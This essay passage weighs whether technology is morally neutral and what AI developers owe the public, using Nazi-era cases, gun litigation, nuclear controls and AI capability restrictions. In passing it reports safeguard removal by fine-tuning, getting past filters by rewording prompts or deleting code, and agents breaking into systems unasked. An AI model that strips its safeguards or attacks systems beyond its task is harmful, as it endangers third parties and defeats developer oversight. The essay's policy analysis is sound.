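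She might also say that refusals are too easy to remove to be part of what the model is. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of an OpenAI model's refusal training by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. That is a strong reason for a company to control who can retrain its models, but it doesn't show that the original model lacked the value. Degesch could leave the warning irritant out of Zyklon B just as easily, but the irritant still made the tins that contained it safer.

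Her best answer is to talk about tendencies instead of values. She can accept that some models tend to refuse dangerous requests while others tend to break into strangers' computers, and that the first tendency is much better for everyone. She would deny only that calling either tendency a moral value in the model is helpful. The results of the text games can't refute this, because the games measured tendencies too.

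But this version of neutrality does not support the usual conclusion that everything depends on the user. A hospital choosing between two AI agents would need to find out how their developers trained them and how they behave when a task goes wrong. A supplier who said only that both are just tools would not have given the hospital that information.

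## Who is responsible, and what should be restricted

Even if the neutrality thesis is true, a supplier can be to blame, like a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man threatening to stab his neighbour. To excuse all makers and sellers of artefacts, a defender of the thesis must also claim that people who supply the means for a harmful act aren't responsible for it unless they also commit it. Hardly anyone believes this. Most legal systems punish people who knowingly supply a murder weapon, regardless of whether the weapon is neutral.

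Anyone who supplies the means to a foreseeable harm needs a justification. A knife seller has a good one, because his customers need to cut food, very few of them will stab anybody, and those few could easily find another knife. But this justification depends on facts about his customers and their alternatives, and similar facts may not hold for other sellers. Someone who calls gas chambers neutral but refuses to build one because she can predict the murders already accepts that the justification depends on such facts.

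### The technician's defence

Albert Speer was Hitler's architect and, from 1942, the minister in charge of German arms production. At the Nuremberg trial, as Miller relates, he denied responsibility for the extermination of the Jews and said he dealt with the technical side of buildings and took no interest in politics. He did accept a general share of responsibility as one of the regime's leaders. The judges sentenced him to 20 years in prison, mainly for his part in the forced labour programme. They found that he had demanded workers for his factories knowing that many would be foreigners working under compulsion. He was guilty because of what he had asked for and what he knew, even where the factory itself was neutral. A ball-bearing factory, for example, would have been the same building with willing workers inside.

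In his memoirs, Speer admitted to exploiting "the technician's often blind devotion to his task". He wrote that technicians were "without any scruples about their activities" because technology seemed morally neutral to them. Speer had a motive for spreading the blame, and historians have since shown that he lied about how much he knew. Still, he incriminates himself as well as his staff here, and the problem he describes is real, because engineers who leave every moral question to the user are relying on the user to consider it.

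### Forge's case against designing weapons

Forge goes much further than asking engineers to think about their customers. In a review of one of his books, Leveringhaus summarises his view as being that inventing, developing and improving weapons is "neither morally permissible nor excusable". The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Harming people is wrong unless there is a justification for it.
2. People who provide the means to harm need a justification too.
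3. Weapons designers provide such means.
4. The usual justification, defence and deterrence, can excuse fighting some wars, but it can't excuse designing weapons.

Step 4 is the controversial one. Forge defends it by arguing that designers cannot know how people will later use a design. A soldier defending a town can see whom he is shooting at, but a designer produces instructions that other people can copy, sell, steal or work out by taking the weapon apart, and that may outlast the government she meant to help.

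Forge also holds that nobody is responsible for harm that nobody could have foreseen. This doesn't excuse the designer of a new rifle, because she can foresee that people will use it to shoot other people, even if she can't tell which people or whether they will deserve it. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is in much the same position, and not knowing which child would be hurt is no defence.

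A critic can reply that a designer who refuses to work on weapons can't foresee the consequences either. American engineers began developing the Patriot air defence missile during the Cold War, and since 2023 Ukraine has used it to shoot down missiles aimed at Kyiv. If those engineers had refused because they couldn't know who would use their design, they also wouldn't have known whom they were leaving undefended. Forge's best answer is that we have a stricter duty not to harm people than to protect them, so uncertainty should count against providing the weapon. People who reject that ranking of duties will not accept his conclusion.

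Some designers also know more than others about who will use their work. An engineer working on interceptors in Kyiv in 2023 had a very good idea of who would use them the following month, though not of who would have the plans in 2060. Designers' ignorance therefore supports a demanding burden of proof, especially for designs that will last and spread, but it doesn't establish that no weapon could meet it. Forge sets dual-use technology aside, so even if he is right about rifles, judging the makers of computers requires a separate argument.

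### Blaming the machine

Pitt, by contrast, worries that if people can call an object bad, they will blame it and excuse themselves. In a passage Miller quotes, he writes that "you can't blame the machine" because a person chose to use it.

A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada denied liability for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal understood this defence as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 it rejected the defence and ordered the airline to pay.

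Miller replies that the worry about excuses also applies to the "just a tool" argument, since weapons companies and dealers escape blame by saying that they merely provide neutral tools. He adds that technology does make people do things. For example, a workplace toilet seat that is sloped to make sitting uncomfortable gets employees back to their desks sooner. Pitt could say that the employees still choose to stand up, but someone who blames the seat's designer and the manager who bought it is blaming people rather than a machine.

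Blaming the maker also doesn't make the user less guilty. When the court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch over his sales of Zyklon B, the SS men who had used the gas remained just as guilty. Pitt is right that users shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by blaming an object, but that doesn't excuse the maker.

### Gun makers in court

Mexico has one gun shop, and most guns that police find at its crime scenes come from the United States. In 2021 its government sued American gun companies, including Smith & Wesson, for helping to arm the drug cartels.

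The companies had unusual legal protection because a 2005 law, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, blocks most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit with their products. One exception applies if a company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and the violation was a sufficiently direct cause of the harm. Mexico argued that this exception applied because the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales. It said they had knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers, failed to control their distributors, and designed and advertised guns to appeal to the cartels.

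On 5 June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico. In the opinion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan accepts that some dealers sell to Mexican traffickers and that the manufacturers know it. But someone who knows about a crime aids it only if he also takes part in it as something he wants to bring about.

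Kagan compared two earlier cases. In 1943, the Court held that a mail-order pharmacy was guilty for supplying morphine to a small-town doctor who distributed it illegally. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but this one bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his biggest orders and kept supplying him after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it. In the second case, from 2023, victims of an ISIS attack sued Twitter and other social media companies for letting the group's supporters use their sites. The Court held that the companies had treated ISIS like their billion other users and had at most "stood back and watched".

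The Court thought Mexico's case was more like the second. The manufacturers sell to independent distributors, who supply the dealers, and Mexico had not named a single rogue dealer or illegal sale. The design claims failed because law-abiding buyers want the same features as the cartels do, and the AR-15, which cartels like, is also the most popular rifle in the United States.

The Court also relied on a distinction between doing something and failing to prevent it. *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* comment, argues that this distinction is too easy to manipulate. A driver who hits a pedestrian has failed to brake, but nobody would call that inaction. A company with a long sales record can similarly describe its next shipment as a mere failure to stop its usual business. This criticism seems right, because shipping another crate of rifles is plainly an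 action. Mexico's case still fails, though, because its complaint was also too vague. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson rested her vote on that vagueness in a separate opinion.

The Court decided only whether Mexico's allegations, if true, would amount to aiding and abetting. It did not consider whether the companies had been careless, because carelessness alone would not have been enough for Mexico to win under the Act. It also left open whether the companies' conduct was a direct enough cause of the harm, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* notes. The ruling therefore doesn't give the companies blanket immunity, as Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* notes in its title.

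Afterwards Smith & Wesson's lawyer, Noel Francisco, said in a statement reported by the ABA Journal that the Court had agreed "we are not legally responsible for criminals misusing that product". His claim is only about legal responsibility. Congress passed the Act so that elected politicians, rather than courts, would decide what gun companies owe the public. That may be a good reason to keep such cases out of court, but it doesn't settle whether a gun company is doing enough.

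### When grave harm is rare

According to Kagan's opinion, an ordinary merchant doesn't become an accomplice just by knowing that some fraction of his customers will misuse his goods. This rule is sensible for hammers but less reassuring for a general-purpose AI model, where the fraction may be tiny but the worst misuse could kill thousands. A device that does good 999 times in 1,000 can still do more harm than good overall if the remaining use is harmful enough.

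The law of negligence offers a better starting point. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is careless if they leave out a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of being used to kill 100,000 people. That is an average of 10 deaths a year. A precaution that halves the risk would save an average of 5 lives a year, so if we value each life at $10 million, the company should be willing to spend up to $50 million a year on that precaution. The number of people who use the model for harmless tasks, such as writing emails, doesn't change the calculation.

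The precaution's value depends on the 1 in 10,000 figure. If the figure is 1 in a million, the precaution is worth only $500,000 a year. Nobody knows the figure, but a developer can find out more than its customers can. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) therefore recommends that developers assess a model's dangerous capabilities before release and share what they learn. Ignorance is a poor excuse if a developer avoided testing in order to claim it.

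A developer's other duties depend on how much control it keeps. If customers use the model through the company's own servers, the company can notice and cut off a user who keeps asking about nerve agents. It can't do this once people have downloaded the weights, so it has to be more certain that the model is safe before releasing them. When an AI agent breaks into a computer system that nobody asked it to attack, there may be no customer at fault to share the blame with the developer.

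### If AI is like a bomb

If makers share responsibility for foreseeable uses, they need to be able to refuse some customers. In early 2026 this brought Anthropic into conflict with the American government. Its contracts with the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, Pete Hegseth, the department's head, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which could stop military contractors from using its models in their government work.

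The technology analyst Ben Thompson defended the government's reasoning in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published that March. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson took the comparison literally and wrote that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. To the extent that AI is that powerful, he argued, Anthropic must either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei. Thompson also thinks elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, but his main argument is about what a powerful state will tolerate.

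Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had used the comparison in 2024 to argue that start-ups shouldn't be left to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise," he wrote. The economist Noah Smith sided with Thompson in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, arguing that a state can't function without a monopoly on force.

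Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, replied in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, March 2026). He wrote that "a nuclear bomb does one thing," whereas AI is more like industrialisation, which transformed the whole economy. Industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, including chemical weapons and the atomic bomb itself, and free societies restricted those weapons without giving the government control of every factory. Patel therefore wants laws against specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and laws to stop the government from using AI for mass surveillance. He also objects that several companies can build advanced AI, so the government could have hired one of Anthropic's competitors.

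Patel's first objection compares a single device, a warhead, with the entire field of AI. It would be fairer to compare AI with nuclear technology, which includes power stations and cancer treatment, or a warhead with an AI model that somebody has adapted to design poisons.

The first objection also doesn't really answer Thompson, whose argument is about power. A technology could have thousands of peaceful uses and still make its owner strong enough to defy a government. Governments have commandeered ordinary industry when they thought enough was at stake. Having many uses did not protect the car factories in 1942, when the American government stopped the production of civilian cars so that the factories could make tanks and aircraft. There were legal limits, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills without authority from Congress.

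Patel's second objection is the better one. If half a dozen companies can build similar models, none of them can dictate terms to the state. He admits he would change his mind if one company alone could build overwhelmingly powerful systems. He and Thompson therefore disagree largely about the future of the industry, and an analogy with bombs or factories can't settle that.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, had already made a more careful case against the comparison in the magazine AI Frontiers. They were arguing against proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. They give three differences:

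- AI has many more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy.
- A nuclear chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can control, and AI has no equivalent ingredient.
- Even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

The second difference matters most for deciding what to restrict. The third may disappear, since Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence could give its first owner a lasting lead. They also say AI is "not a weapon at all." That is true of the technology in general, but we still have to decide how to treat a particular system that can carry out a cyberattack.

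### Restricting inputs

Patel's history leaves out an important part of how governments dealt with nuclear and chemical weapons. Besides banning destructive uses, they restricted the ingredients so that fewer countries and people could make the weapons.

A country can't build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency track these materials at civilian plants and aim to detect the loss of as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. Plant owners have to accept these inspections even if they have no interest in weapons.

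Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) opposes copying this system for AI, yet calls the agency's safeguards "extraordinarily successful", apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. The safeguards also failed to stop North Korea. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara expected in the early 1960s that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Today nine countries have them, including the four that had already tested a bomb when he made the forecast. Inspections were only part of the reason, because alliances and American pressure also persuaded countries such as West Germany to do without the bomb. But a law against using nuclear weapons could hardly have limited their spread this much on its own.

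Governments control chemicals in a similar way. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers both poisons and their precursors, the chemicals used to make them. In 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made with imported ingredients, a group of countries led by Australia began to coordinate their export controls on precursors.

The law can restrict even a common household chemical. Bombers have made explosives from concentrated hydrogen peroxide, so the EU bars the public from buying it above 12 per cent strength without a licence. Weaker solutions, which people use to bleach hair and clean wounds, are still on sale.

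Punishing misuse afterwards works tolerably well for burglary but badly when one crime could kill thousands of people, since an attacker who expects to die isn't afraid of prison and no court can undo the damage. Smith imagines an angry teenager who gets an AI agent to design a deadly virus and order a sample from a laboratory. Releasing a deadly virus is already illegal, but that probably wouldn't stop him. A ban on end uses also assumes that somebody chooses the end use, which isn't always true of AI agents.

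Patel distrusts earlier controls because a government could abuse them. He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "mass persuasion risk" are so vague that officials could use them to ban a model for criticising the president's tariffs. This is a serious objection to vague rules, but officials have little room to reinterpret a precise term such as "12 per cent hydrogen peroxide".

It is harder to decide what a precise rule for AI would restrict. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium, because only a few companies can make the best ones. Horowitz and Kahn point out that smugglers have taken large numbers of them to China, that Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Nuclear controls also fail sometimes, and Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can gain time. But people also use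 advanced chips for weather forecasts and medical research, and a trained model, unlike plutonium, can be copied easily. Chip controls can therefore slow the training of new models, but they do much less to restrict a model already on the internet.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather rely on bodies that set standards for particular industries, such as the US Food and Drug Administration. The FDA requires companies to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before they sell it, so this example is closer to an input control than to Patel's ban on harmful uses.

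### Restricting capabilities

Anderljung and Hazell suggest a middle course of restricting the specific AI capabilities that are much more useful for harm than for good. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, filter requests and answers, or check who the customer is. Anderljung and Hazell accept that nearly every restriction will also hinder some good uses, and they think it is usually better to limit or punish harm later, when more is known about what someone was doing. They would restrict capabilities when those later measures are too weak, the potential harm is large, and the restriction can be targeted accurately.

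They combine two ratios to judge a restriction. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total good from proper use. The second is how much the restriction affects misuse relative to proper use. (They invert the second ratio in one place, but their final formula uses it correctly.) If the product of the two ratios is more than 1, the restriction prevents more harm than good.

In an example with invented numbers, each good use is worth 1 unit and each misuse does 50,000 units of harm. A filter blocks 80 per cent of misuses and, by mistake, 1 per cent of good uses.

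| Per million requests | No restriction | Filter | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good uses that go ahead | 999,990 | about 990,000 | 0 |
| Misuses that go ahead | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Good minus harm, in units | about +500,000 | about +890,000 | 0 |

The first ratio is 0.5, because misuse does half as much harm as proper use does good. A total ban stops misuse and proper use equally, so its second ratio is 1 and the product is 0.5, which means the ban would do more harm than good. The filter's second ratio is 80, so its product is 40. A model can therefore do far more good than harm and still need a filter. But if attackers learned to reword their requests until the filter caught only 2 per cent of them, the harm it prevented would barely outweigh the good it blocked.

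A restriction can be accurate only if harmful requests look different from harmless ones. For software that designs molecules, Anderljung and Hazell propose blocking results above a certain predicted toxicity, with an approval process for researchers who need them, such as those developing antidotes. This seems workable because few customers want highly toxic molecules. It is much harder to stop a model from writing fraudulent emails aimed at a particular person, since a good one looks like an ordinary business email. In 2023, image filters both blocked harmless requests and missed harmful ones. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 rejected a request for Joe Biden in a funny hat, while someone could get a violent picture by asking for a horse lying in red liquid.

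Since then, legislators have put the strictest limits on capabilities with the fewest good uses. Anderljung and Hazell cited DeepNude, an app that removed people's clothes in photographs, as an example of something that shouldn't exist. In 2026 England and Wales made it a crime to supply such tools, and the EU banned them.

When a capability has important good uses, companies have instead restricted who can use it. Attackers and defenders both need to find security flaws, so blocking that ability for everyone would take it away from defenders too. Anthropic, for example, divided one model into Mythos, for approved organisations, and Fable, for everyone else. Its safeguards have also caught harmless biology questions, a problem that Anderljung and Hazell predicted.

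This arrangement makes the company a gatekeeper, and Thompson objects to that. He thinks that if all AI systems were closed, their owners would have unimaginable power, and that widely available models are the best defence against dangerous ones. That may be true of cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. The argument is less convincing for poisons and viruses, since knowing how to make one doesn't protect anyone from it.

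Restrictions on access also stop working once people can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards. In some early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could turn off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Patel expects others to match today's best models within about a year. A would-be poisoner with such a model would still need to get the ingredients and make the poison. Anderljung and Hazell think that controls at that stage, such as requiring chemical synthesis companies to screen their orders, probably matter even more than restrictions on the AI.
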